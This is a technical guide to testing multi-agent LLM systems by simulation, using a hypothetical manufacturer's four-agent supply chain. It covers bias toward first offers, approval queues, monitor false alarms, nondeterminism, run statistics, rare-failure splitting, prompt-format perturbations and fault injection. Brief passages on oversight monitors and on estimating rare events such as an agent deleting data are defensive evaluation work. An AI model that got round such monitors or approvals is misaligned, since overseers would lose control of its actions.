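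Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smallest for GPT-4.1 choosing among contractors, which picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

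The communication layer probably explains this. If an assistant fetches its messages and finds only one acceptable proposal, its context contains an offer and a way to pay for it, but nothing to compare it with. If it waited until all the proposals had arrived, it would see them together. In Kireyev's hotel tasks, which showed the options together, 23 of the 28 models responded to the hotels' features, and only five small models nearly always took the first one listed. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards the first option in LLM shopping agents, so waiting for all the offers may not remove the effect entirely.

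It is less clear how much buyers lose by taking the first offer, because that offer may also be the best. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit (value minus price) fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 4.3% with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that the assistants contact more unsuitable businesses, receive more poor early offers and accept them. Yet GPT-4o lost the least despite being one of the models most inclined to take the first offer, so there must be other causes. The agents also did not learn from earlier purchases, whereas a buyer that remembered several bad first offers might wait longer.

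Microsoft has since described the result differently, as "almost 80 to 100%" in a talk on *Magentic Marketplace* and "up to 93%" in its announcement of a later benchmark, *SocialReasoning-Bench*. The benchmark tests newer models in a different setup, where each buyer faces one seller, who always proposes first. In 95% of these negotiations, GPT-4.1 neither bargained carefully nor got a good price. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did bargain carefully, but still got poor prices about 90% of the time. Newer agents may therefore be less likely to accept an opening offer without a counter-offer, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they would wait for a second seller.

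Going first also matters in bargaining over price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), average prices were lower when the buyer made the opening offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market influenced later offers, even those from agents on the other side. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), however, who proposed first affected the opening offers but not the number of rounds.

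Training can make an agent rely less on early signals. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) compares transcripts of a seller agent facing three buyers. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer whose opening bid was slightly higher and captured 1.5% of the available gain. After training, it sounded out all three and captured 84.7%. These are single examples, but they show why even a retrained version of the same model should be tested again.

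A simulation can measure how often the manufacturer's agent would wait for a cheaper quote in real use only if the suppliers' replies arrive after realistic delays. Suppose supplier A quotes $20.40 per kit within minutes, B quotes $19.10 after two hours and C quotes $18.70 the next day. On an order of 10,500 kits, choosing A over C costs an extra $17,850. The agent may buy from A every time if the simulated suppliers all answer instantly in alphabetical order, and it may always find the cheapest quote if the program holds every quote until the next evening.

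### Permissions, approvals and human attention

Safeguards affect what agents do next. When the purchasing software refuses an order, the refusal enters the agent's history, and the agent makes a new plan. A simulation without safeguards therefore overstates some damage and misses problems that the safeguards cause, such as a factory standing idle while an order awaits approval.

A simulation should enforce each rule where the deployed system does, whether in software or in a prompt. In Emergence World, the software blocked any tool call that failed its conditions, whatever the agent had written. An instruction in a prompt only makes a forbidden call less likely. Reid and colleagues noted in 2026 that approval steps can be part of the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. Engineers who write a simpler loop for the simulation may therefore leave these steps out by accident.

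Human reviewers in the simulation need realistic working hours and workloads. In a hypothetical case, the four agents send a manager 25 requests a day, but the manager can handle only 20. After ten working days, 50 requests are waiting and a new one takes two and a half days to be reviewed, so an urgent order for steel comes too late. The simulation would hide this delay if the manager answered at once or if the clock stopped until the manager decided. Reid and colleagues' list of safety concerns about multi-agent systems includes oversight becoming overloaded before humans can intervene.

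Even when the queue doesn't grow, a manager may have too little time to check each request carefully. A manager with an hour a day for approvals can spend five minutes on each of 12 requests, but only one minute on each of 60. The simulated manager should therefore miss more errors on busy days. To estimate how many, the company can plant a few mistakes among the requests it gives its own managers. The test should use the workload the company expects in full deployment, because a small pilot leaves more time for each request.

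Monitoring also creates work for people. If the agents exchange 1,500 messages a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, someone has to read about 30 false alarms a day. If one real problem occurs in a month of 20 working days, that person has to find it among roughly 600 false alarms. The simulation should include the harmless messages and let the agents keep ordering and booking until a person has opened the alarm and acted on it.

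### A manifest for the supply chain

Published simulations often omit such details. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014), a review of grid models like Nowak and May's, criticizes authors for often letting cells update at different times without mentioning it. These choices can be recorded in a manifest, a list that compares the deployed system with the simulated one part by part. The manufacturer's manifest could look like this, with illustrative entries.

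| Component | In deployment | In the simulation | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One dated model version for all four agents | Same | None |
| System prompts | Version 14 | Version 14 | None |
| Tools | Company software and suppliers' systems | Sandboxed copies; a tool simulator for suppliers | Suppliers' replies may look right but be wrong |
| Context limit | 200,000 tokens, then a summary | Same | Runs under 34 working days never reach it |
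| Sampling and reasoning settings | Recorded at release | Same | None |
| Starting memory | Empty at launch | Empty, or one of five six-month warm-ups | Warm-up memories describe simulated suppliers |
| Channels | Forecasting to procurement and planning; procurement to planning; planning to logistics | Same | None |
| Message format | Fixed fields for quantity and date | Same | None |
| Shared stock report | Refreshed every night | Same | None |
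| Lost messages and retries | Repeated after one minute | Same rule; loss rate from company logs | Logs predate the agents |
| Timing of actions | Whenever a message arrives | All agents act once a day | No reaction to another agent's decision until the next day |
| Permissions | Purchasing software blocks orders over a limit | Same code | None |
| Approvals | One manager, about 20 requests a day | Decisions and delays sampled from past approvals | No past request was as large as 105,000 kits |
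| Monitoring | Automatic monitor alerts a duty manager | Same monitor; simulated manager | Response time is an estimate |

A program can check many of the "None" entries by comparing the files and settings on both sides before each run. For every other entry, the team should note whether the difference is likely to make the system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Having the agents act once a day could do either, because it gives the manager a night to catch the 105K error before the trucks are booked but stops the planning agent from questioning the order within minutes. The team can repeat some runs with agents acting as messages arrive and see whether the losses change.

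When someone changes an entry in the deployment column, the earlier results describe a system that the company no longer plans to release. The team then has to update the simulation and repeat the runs that the change could affect.

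## Deciding how long to run and how many times

Even with a complete manifest, two runs of the same configuration usually end differently. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reset the software to an identical state before every attempt, but one model's three attempts at the same task scored from 0 to 0.679, a largely finished job. A single run of the manufacturer's supply chain could likewise show a quiet quarter or a disaster, so the team has to decide how many runs it needs and how long each should last.

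### Why a seed does not fix a run

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order next, a 20.2% chance of escalating the case, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance of refusing the request. The software draws a number between 0 and 1. The agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. An algorithm generates these numbers by turning a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence. The same seed should therefore produce the same choices, but in practice it often doesn't, because other things vary too.

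Rounding is one reason the same model can give different answers to the same question. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order can differ between chips, and it can change on the same chip when a busier server processes more users' requests together. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a Qwen3 model answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a speed test that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic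 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another engine that runs models.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) found that such tiny differences either vanished or grew rapidly in the early layers of two small models. When they adjusted the input so that two candidate tokens were almost tied, changes too small to carry meaning kept switching which one ranked higher. They suspect that rounding causes a significant share of failures in multi-agent systems, but they tested no agents. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding should therefore matter most in close decisions, such as whether the procurement agent orders now or checks first.

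Message timing adds variation that a single agent doesn't have, since a delay of one second can change which agent acts first. A shared seed can make this worse, because if all the agents draw from one sequence of random numbers and two of them act in the opposite order, each gets the number meant for the other. Giving every agent its own sequence solves that problem, but the messages can still arrive in a different order.

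The environment also varies between runs. Demand, deliveries and breakdowns involve chance, and the models that play managers or stand in for tools also sample their text. A call may time out and trigger a retry in one run but not in another. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a "fingerprint" of the system to help them track changes to its hosted models, but warns that identical requests may still give slightly different outputs.

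Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, this setting cut one coding agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, and results varied just as much between repeats. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that companies need not make every model call repeatable, as long as the differences don't affect the business process.

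Seeds are still useful for the parts the team controls, such as giving two versions of an approval rule the same demand and the same late trucks. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning by LLM agents, also ran the methods it compared on the same day. To re-examine a particular run, the team should save every model output and tool response and replay them.

### One run, one observation

Messages in the same run affect one another, so thousands of messages from one simulation are not thousands of independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that in half of all runs someone catches the misread chart at once, and in the other half the agents repeat the wrong figure in 60% of their messages. Across all runs, 30% of messages are wrong, but a team that collects 1,000 messages from a single run will find either about 600 wrong ones or none. If it treats them as independent observations, the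 usual formulas give a 95% interval of 57% to 63% in the first case and an upper limit of 0.3% in the second. Neither range includes the true average of 30%.

The variance for one message from a randomly chosen run is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For the average of 1,000 messages from one run, the variance is about 0.3² = 0.09, because that average is close to either 0.6 or 0, and both are 0.3 away from the mean. Since 0.21 divided by 0.09 is 2.3, the 1,000 messages give the team only as much information about the average as two or three messages from separate runs would, and another 1,000 from the same run would add almost none.

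Each run therefore counts as one independent sample. The team should reduce each run to one number, such as its total cost or whether the rush order went through, and calculate confidence intervals from those numbers. Counting the four agents in a run as separate samples would also be a mistake, because they have read the same forecast and each other's messages.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) counted each run as one observation. Each run had eight copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing about how to divide a budget. The copies answered a short personality questionnaire at the start and end of the run. In some runs they discussed the budget for 30 rounds in between, and in others they did not interact. One scenario had eight runs with discussion and five without, which makes 104 agents but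 only 13 observations. The answers shifted more in every run with discussion than in any run without. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and only one puts the eight largest shifts together, so the probability of getting this result by chance is about 0.0008.

The shift was small, about 0.18 points per personality trait on the questionnaire's scale. Copies that wrote the same amount without conversation partners shifted about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that conversation in particular changes agents. But agents that share a history are not independent whether or not their personalities drift, so the argument for counting runs doesn't depend on this experiment.

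By the same counting, three runs of each of two configurations are too few to show a difference at the usual 5% threshold. There are 20 ways to divide the six results between the two configurations, so even if all three runs of one beat all three of the other, chance would produce a separation that clean, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. Four runs of each are just enough, because the chance of such a separation falls to 2.9%. Yet *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), for example, ran its 200-round conversations only three times per condition by default.

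Runs can also share a history. If 200 runs all start from the same six-month warm-up, they provide only one observation of how a warm-up affects the results.

### How many runs

If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, which is very close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 clean runs, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the simulation is at most about 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

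If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 runs on average, the team needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With only 1,000 runs, the chance of missing it is about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

When failures do occur, a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Two failures in 200 runs give an estimated rate of 1%, but the 95% interval extends from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A company that could tolerate the lower figure might well refuse to deploy at the higher one. If the engineers then fix the fault behind the two failures, they have to restart the count. The team should also choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the rate looks acceptable, it will tend to stop when the measured rate happens to be low.

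Comparing two versions takes more runs than checking one. If a new approval rule cuts failures from 10% to 5%, the team needs about 430 runs of each version, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the rule cuts failures from 2% to 1%, the team needs about 2,300 runs of each.

Measuring cost takes fewer runs than counting failures because every run produces a cost figure. In the Beer Game with Llama 4 Maverick, costs varied between runs by roughly 40% of their average. With that much variation, about 63 runs of each version are enough to detect a 20% difference in average cost. However, a rule can lower the average cost without making rare disasters less likely.

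Published run counts can be misleading because a single run may include many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect a two-point improvement, but each run covers 500 coding tasks, for a total of 4,500 attempts per agent.

### What a run costs

For example, if each of the four agents takes 200 turns (a turn is one call to its model) and each call processes 20,000 tokens on average, a run uses 4 × 200 × 20,000 = 16 million tokens. The table uses a made-up price of $1 per million tokens and excludes the cost of the models that play people and tools.

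| Runs, all without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 480 million | $480 |
| 300 | 1% | 4.8 billion | $4,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 48 billion | $48,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the bound multiplies the cost by ten. $4,800 is little for a decision that could commit millions of dollars. The 3,000 runs may also be affordable, but they would still be too few to assess a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

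Lengthening runs raises the bill faster than adding runs, because an agent's context grows and the model has to process it again at every turn. In the previous section's example, the procurement agent's work added 6,000 tokens a day. If all four agents work at that rate and each take 30 turns a day, each turn adds 200 tokens. After 200 turns, or nearly seven working days, an agent's context has grown to 40,000 tokens, so its average over the run is the 20,000 used above. A run twice as long has twice as many turns and twice the average context, so it uses four times as many tokens. Token use grows this way until the context reaches its limit and the scaffold shortens it.

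### How long a run should be

A run has to be long enough for the feared failure to develop. For the manufacturer, three periods set the minimum:

- **The slowest feedback loop.** A standard order takes ten working days to arrive. If managers review stock monthly, it can take another 21 working days before the delivery affects the next order. One circuit takes about 31 days, and the team needs two, or 62 days, to see whether an error grows.
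- **Memory turnover.** The context fills up on the 34th working day. The run has to continue well past that point to show how agents behave when they rely on a summary.
- **The business cycle.** The forecasting agent reads a sales report every quarter, or about every 63 working days. The run must include at least one report and the orders that follow. Starting just before a report saves the wait.

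Together these suggest about 70 working days. Other simulations also take their length from the process they represent. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a run has 40 monthly rounds, chosen to fit budget cycles and benchmark releases. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran 30 simulations of a technology forum, each covering 30 days, and compared them with 30 separate 30-day periods from a real forum.

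A 70-day run with 30 turns a day and an average context of about 100,000 tokens uses 840 million tokens, more than 50 times as many as the short run. The budget for 300 short runs pays for only five long ones. Even if all five finish without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

Longer runs also give the simulator's own errors more time to build up. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, simulated how people on Chinese social media respond to events and compared the results with real posts. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. All three existing methods did much worse when the simulations covered whole events instead of a short initial stretch. The gap rose from 0.11 to 1.83 for the simplest method and from 0.049 to 1.25 for the best of the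 three. The researchers' own method, which tracks the share of each opinion both as numbers and in a written summary, rose from 0.045 to 0.31. They explain the drift with a small calculation showing that if simulated people lean even slightly towards the majority view, the majority grows at every step.

That study simulated human opinion, and much of its error came from models behaving unlike people, so its result applies more to the simulated managers and customers than to the four agents. But numerical errors also add up. If the real factory uses 168 kits a day and the simulated one uses 160, the simulated stock is off by 40 kits after five days and by 560 after 70, which is more than three days' supply. A failure on day 60 is therefore weaker evidence than one on day 5, and the engineers should check whether the simulated world was still plausible when the failure happened.

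Mixing short and long runs makes better use of the budget than choosing a single intermediate length. The costly steps after a misread chart (the rush order, the overtime and the trucks) can all happen within a week, so the team can test for that failure with several hundred short runs. It can use a few 70-day runs to look for slow loops and problems with summaries. The team can then plot the day on which each failure first appears. If failures are still appearing at a steady rate on the last day, the runs are too short. To cover the years of deployment that even the long runs don't reach, the team can start short runs from company records of different months, which also stops simulator errors from accumulating.

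Simple agents that are cheaper to run than LLMs can help with planning. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses many runs with fixed rules in place of the LLMs for its statistics, and fewer LLM runs for insight into the agents' reasoning. The manufacturer could use rule-based agents to find out how long its feedback loops take, but not how often a language model will misread a chart.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

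If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, the team would need about 30,000 ordinary runs to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once. Splitting can greatly reduce that number. The team divides the path to the failure into stages, saves the full state of each run that completes a stage, and restarts many runs from the saved states. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) explains, for failures in computer networks, that the probability of the whole event is the product of the probabilities of its stages. For example, four stages with a probability of 1/10 each give a total probability of 1/10,000.

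An invented result for the 105K error could look like this.

| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasting agent reports a figure ten times too high | 100 | 12 |
| The procurement agent submits the order without questioning it | 100, from the 12 saved states | 8 |
| The manager approves the order | 100, from the 8 saved states | 11 |
| The supplier ships before anyone notices | 100, from the 11 saved states | 9 |

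The estimate is 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.11 × 0.09, or about 1 in 10,500, and it took 400 partial runs. Under favourable assumptions, its 95% interval extends about a factor of three in each direction, and ordinary simulation would need roughly 28,000 complete runs to match that precision. The real interval is wider because runs restarted from the same saved state share a history. The team can measure it by repeating the whole procedure ten times and treating each repetition as one observation.

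Saving the full state is difficult because it includes the record of the simulated world, the clock, all four agents' contexts and memories, undelivered messages, and pending events such as a reply due tomorrow. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that rewinding a conversation doesn't undo a database update. If the procurement agent's context returns to the moment before it ordered but the purchasing database still contains the order, the agent may order again, and the test will report a failure caused by the incomplete rewind. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the files and the matching context after every turn. It forbids programs that keep running in the background, so everything that has to be saved is on disk. Each restarted run then works on its own copy. Speed is a smaller obstacle. *DeltaBox* (2026) puts the time for a snapshot of a complete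 virtual machine at between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

The restarted runs also need fresh random numbers. If the engineers restore the seed along with everything else, they may get 100 copies of the same continuation.

Splitting works only if the team knows the path to the failure. The stages in the table cover a misread chart. If the company is more likely to over-order because two agents misunderstand an email, the procedure will not reveal it, and 1 in 10,500 will greatly underestimate the chance of an excessive order from any cause. Even on the right path, the method's efficiency depends strongly on where the stages begin and end, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) notes that standard ways of measuring progress fail when the event depends on unlikely timing. For the manufacturer, an approval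 that arrives an hour before the manager's weekly review may be much more dangerous than one that arrives an hour after it, so the stages may have to account for timing.

Software can choose the stages itself if it has a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes a version that repeatedly keeps the runs closest to failure and restarts from them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues explain why such scores are hard to find for language models. A score that records only whether an agent has deleted important data stays at "no" until the deletion, so it can't show which runs are getting closer. The ideal score would be the probability that the run will eventually fail, but calculating that is the original problem. Yang and colleagues instead alter a model's weights to make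 the rare event more common, then correct the estimate for the change. For the rarest events in their most easily checked tests, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They tested the method on two small models producing text, and it requires access to the weights, which a company that rents a hosted model does not have.

For the manufacturer, a practical score is the money committed so far, with stages at, say, $200,000, $500,000 and $1 million. All routes to a multimillion-dollar loss, including ones nobody has thought of, have to pass these amounts. This helps only when spending builds up gradually. A single order for 105,000 kits can pass all three amounts at once, leaving no intermediate state from which to restart.

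## Changing the set-up and injecting faults

The manufacturer is testing only one configuration, however often it repeats its runs. Suppose the procurement agent questions the order for 105,000 kits in 270 of 300 runs. The engineers may credit the instruction to compare every order with past purchases, but the agent may follow that instruction only because it comes last in the prompt. If so, adding a paragraph below it will undo the effect. To find out, the team has to make a deliberate change, or perturbation, and run the simulation again.

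Some perturbations change only the presentation, giving the agents the same content in a different wording, order or format, such as a table instead of a paragraph. Others change the system's design, meaning its models, memories, channels or number of agents. A design change may well affect the outcome. For example, agents with longer memories would be expected to place different orders at least sometimes. But if a change in presentation affects the outcome, the result depends on a detail that nobody meant to test.

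### One persona in three formats

Two papers from the University of Southern California measured both kinds of change. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a claim should be stated only as strongly as the perturbations it has withstood allow. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) extends the first paper's experiments.

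In one experiment, agents played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. If both agents cooperated, each earned 3 points, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Every agent had a persona, a short text describing a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. They ran each condition 30 times with models from four families.

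Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their moves with the prose persona and in 23.0% with the list. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The agents' average score also fell by 1.48 points per round, about half the score for steady cooperation.

The three texts differ in wording. The list turns parts of the description into commands, such as "Stay strategic and competitive". But the table uses nearly the same phrases as the list, and agents given the table cooperated in 97.0% of their moves, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

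Other changes of presentation had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player raised cooperation by 19.3 points. Changing the format of the game history shifted cooperation by at most 6.2 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the format shifted it by up to 13.8 points, but even with 30 runs per condition this could be chance.

### What interaction does to a small change

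Let θ stand for the configuration, θₚ for the configuration after perturbation p, and ξ for the chance events in a run. If Y is the outcome, such as the share of cooperative moves, the effect of the perturbation is

Δ(p) = E[Y(θₚ, ξ) − Y(θ, ξ)]

where E is the average over many runs. Its size, S(p), is the same number without the sign.

Ye and colleagues measured this size in two settings. In the first, one LLM agent played against four simple programs, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the agent's last move. The researchers averaged the four sizes. In the second, two LLM agents played each other. Amplification is the difference:

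A(p) = S(p) between two LLM agents − S(p) against fixed programs

A positive value means that the effect was larger between LLM agents. The table gives the sizes in percentage points of cooperation.

| Model | Prose to list, fixed programs | Prose to list, two LLM agents | Prose to table, fixed programs | Prose to table, two LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
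| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction between agents enlarged the effect of switching from prose to a list in three model families and reduced it for DeepSeek. It also nearly erased the large effect that switching from prose to a table had on single GPT-5.2 agents. Testing GPT-5.2 agents one at a time would have made the table look riskier than the list, but the list was what ruined cooperation between two agents. Single-agent tests are therefore a poor way to decide which formats to simulate in full.

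Interaction can enlarge an effect. In an invented example, two agents cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for the rest of the game. If each agent has a 2% chance of starting to defect in any round, both cooperate in an average of 81% of the rounds in a ten-round game. If a new format raises that chance to 15%, the figure falls to 25%. A 13-point rise in each agent's chance of starting to defect therefore lowers the pair's rate of cooperation by 56 points. Interaction can also hide an effect. For instance, a format might make an agent exploit a program that never retaliates but leave it cooperative towards a partner that might retaliate.

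The amplification figures combine the effect of interaction with the effects of two other differences between the paired games and the games against programs. Both agents in a pair received the new format, but only one player did in a game against a program. Agents in pairs were also told in their prompts that their partner was another model with the same instructions, which is itself a reason to cooperate, while agents facing programs were told that the opponent followed an unknown fixed policy.

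### A network of 100 agents

The second experiment placed 100 agents on a simulated social network to discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent had a fixed opinion and an average of about eight neighbours, and saw recent posts only from them. Over 15 rounds, active agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues then measured how far agents kept to their own camp, on a scale where 0 means as much as chance would produce and 1 means no contact between camps.

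Rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose lowered this measure by 0.194. The agents chose the same kind of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, so a test that only counted posts and replies would have found almost no difference. But the agents changed whom they answered, and the share of contacts that crossed between camps rose by 5.15 points. The same change made no clear difference to the measure for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek.

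In May, Ye and colleagues varied a feature that should matter, how often like-minded agents started as neighbours. Going from the lowest to the highest of three levels raised the measure from 0.142 to 0.287. That is a smaller change than the rewriting produced in October, although the two experiments were separate. The share of contacts within a camp rose from 46% to 54% between the lowest and middle levels and then stayed flat, which suggests a threshold.

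The results of the two papers differ for some design changes, so one audit is evidently not enough to show that a design detail does not affect the results. In the May paper, GPT-5.2 agents kept more to their own camp when they saw ten posts instead of five, but making more agents active in each round had no significant effect. In the October paper, making more agents active had a significant effect and the longer feed did not. The papers used different statistical tests, but their estimates also differ: the longer feed added 0.030 in May and 0.001 in October.

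Both papers are about simulations of people, where a result that depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points is weak evidence about society. A company, though, deploys the prompt it has tested, so agents that cooperate only when their instructions are in prose will still cooperate after release unless someone edits the prompt or replaces the model. Both changes are likely, so the company should know how much they would affect the result. The simulated managers and suppliers have no deployed prompt, so the format of their instructions is arbitrary, and the team should always vary it.

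Ye and colleagues offer a checklist, TRAILS, with 13 kinds of change. Five concern presentation: the format, the order and placement of instructions, the wording, the way an agent sees its history, and the order of otherwise identical exchanges. The other eight concern design: the model, the agents' roles and goals, their way of reasoning, their memory, the rules of interaction, any interventions, the structure of the environment, and the size and mix of the population.

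On an accompanying audit card, the team first states its claim and decides which changes ought to affect it. Before seeing any results, the team also sets the number of runs and how large a change would refute the claim. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its safeguards stop at least 80% of tenfold order errors. If the figure falls to 50% when the agents have six months of memories, the claim is "scope-limited" and holds only for new agents. If it falls to 50% when someone turns the prompt into a list, the claim is "implementation-sensitive". The other two possible verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

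### Adding agents in steps

Changing the number of agents can have sudden effects. Reid and colleagues recommend increasing the number during simulation to look for tipping points.

In an invented example, the manufacturer gives every plant its own procurement agent and puts them all in one group chat. One agent posts a wrong steel price, and each time another agent reads a wrong price, it has a 5% chance of believing and repeating it. With 10 agents, each believer convinces an average of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 others, so the error soon dies out, reaching fewer than two agents on average, including the first. With more than 21 agents, each believer at first convinces more than one other on average. In a chat of 40, an error that survives the first few messages reaches about 78% of the agents, and in a chat of 1,000 practically all of them, which even ten thousand runs with 10 agents would not reveal.

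The threshold comes from the number of readers per message. If each agent wrote to only three colleagues, a believer would convince 0.15 others on average, whether the company had 10 agents or 1,000. A result from a small group is therefore more likely to hold in a larger one if each agent still writes to the same number of colleagues.

Shared services create thresholds too. If the purchasing system can handle 500 requests an hour and each agent sends 40, the system keeps up with 12 agents. With 13, the backlog grows by 20 requests an hour, and agents that repeat unanswered requests make it grow faster. Tests with 4, 8 and 12 agents would show no backlog.

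A team can double the number of agents at each step, say from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, with several runs at every size, and then test more sizes around any jump in the results. It also has to decide what else grows with the number of agents. In the fishing game GovSim, five agents can each take 10 tons a month from the lake, but ten agents in the same lake can take only 5 tons each, so that run would test scarcity as much as group size. The manufacturer should follow its own expansion plans in the simulation, with new plants bringing new orders and trucks but perhaps no second manager to approve requests.

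Large groups become too expensive to test in full. In a group chat, each agent reads what all the others write, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the group's size. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the tokens by 10,000. The team can instead measure how often one agent believes another in a group of a few dozen LLM agents, then use that rate in a large simulation with simple rules. This assumes the rate stays the same in a larger group. Reid and colleagues expect the pressure to conform to rise as more agents agree, in which case the simple simulation would make the large group look safer than it is.

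### Causing failures on purpose

Even a good set of configurations may run for months of simulated time without anything going wrong. In fault injection, the team causes a failure deliberately and watches what follows. Reid and colleagues consider this better suited to rare failures than repeating normal runs many times. The manufacturer could start with these faults:

| Fault | How the team causes it | What could go wrong |
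|---|---|---|
| Lost message | The message system drops procurement's delivery notice | Planning orders the same materials again |
| Malformed message | The quantity field arrives empty | The receiving agent fills in a number of its own |
| Contradictory tool results | One tool reports 4,000 kits in stock, another 400 | Two agents act on different figures |
| Failed service | The purchasing system is down for a day | Agents queue the same order several times |
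| Malfunctioning agent | The forecasting agent reports ten times the real demand | The other three commit money to it |
| Sudden shortage | The steel supplier delivers half of every order | Agents for different plants outbid each other |

The best place to introduce a fault is usually the software between the agents, because the agents' prompts then stay as they will be in deployment. A malfunctioning agent is harder to imitate. A model instructed to make mistakes may write odd messages that alert the other agents to the fault, whereas a real misreading comes with a confident explanation. Engineers can reuse real errors instead. The test of the forecasting agent on 10,000 charts, described earlier, would yield about 20 misreadings, and they can insert each one into a run.

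Reid and colleagues add subtler disturbances, such as withholding information from one agent, giving two agents contradictory goals or imposing a deadline. They also advise that the people looking for weaknesses work independently of the developers, or at least have incentives to find problems, because developers are under pressure to deliver on time.

Fault injection measures what happens after a fault, so the team needs a separate estimate of how often the fault occurs. Suppose the company reads 200 charts a year, the agent misreads one in 500 by a factor of ten, and 20% of injected misreadings end in a shipped rush order. The company should expect 200 × 1/500 × 0.2 = 0.08 such orders a year, or one every 12 to 13 years. If the agent actually misreads charts five times as often, the company should expect one every two and a half years.

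### Containment, amplification and recovery

Containment is the share of faulted runs in which the error stays inside a boundary the team chose in advance. In an invented example of 100 runs with the wrong forecast, the procurement agent questions the figure in 70, the manager stops the order in another 18, and the order reaches the supplier in the remaining 12. Containment is 70% at the procurement agent and 88% at the company's boundary. The team should also run a case in which demand really rises tenfold, since a system that blocks every large order would score 100% on containment.

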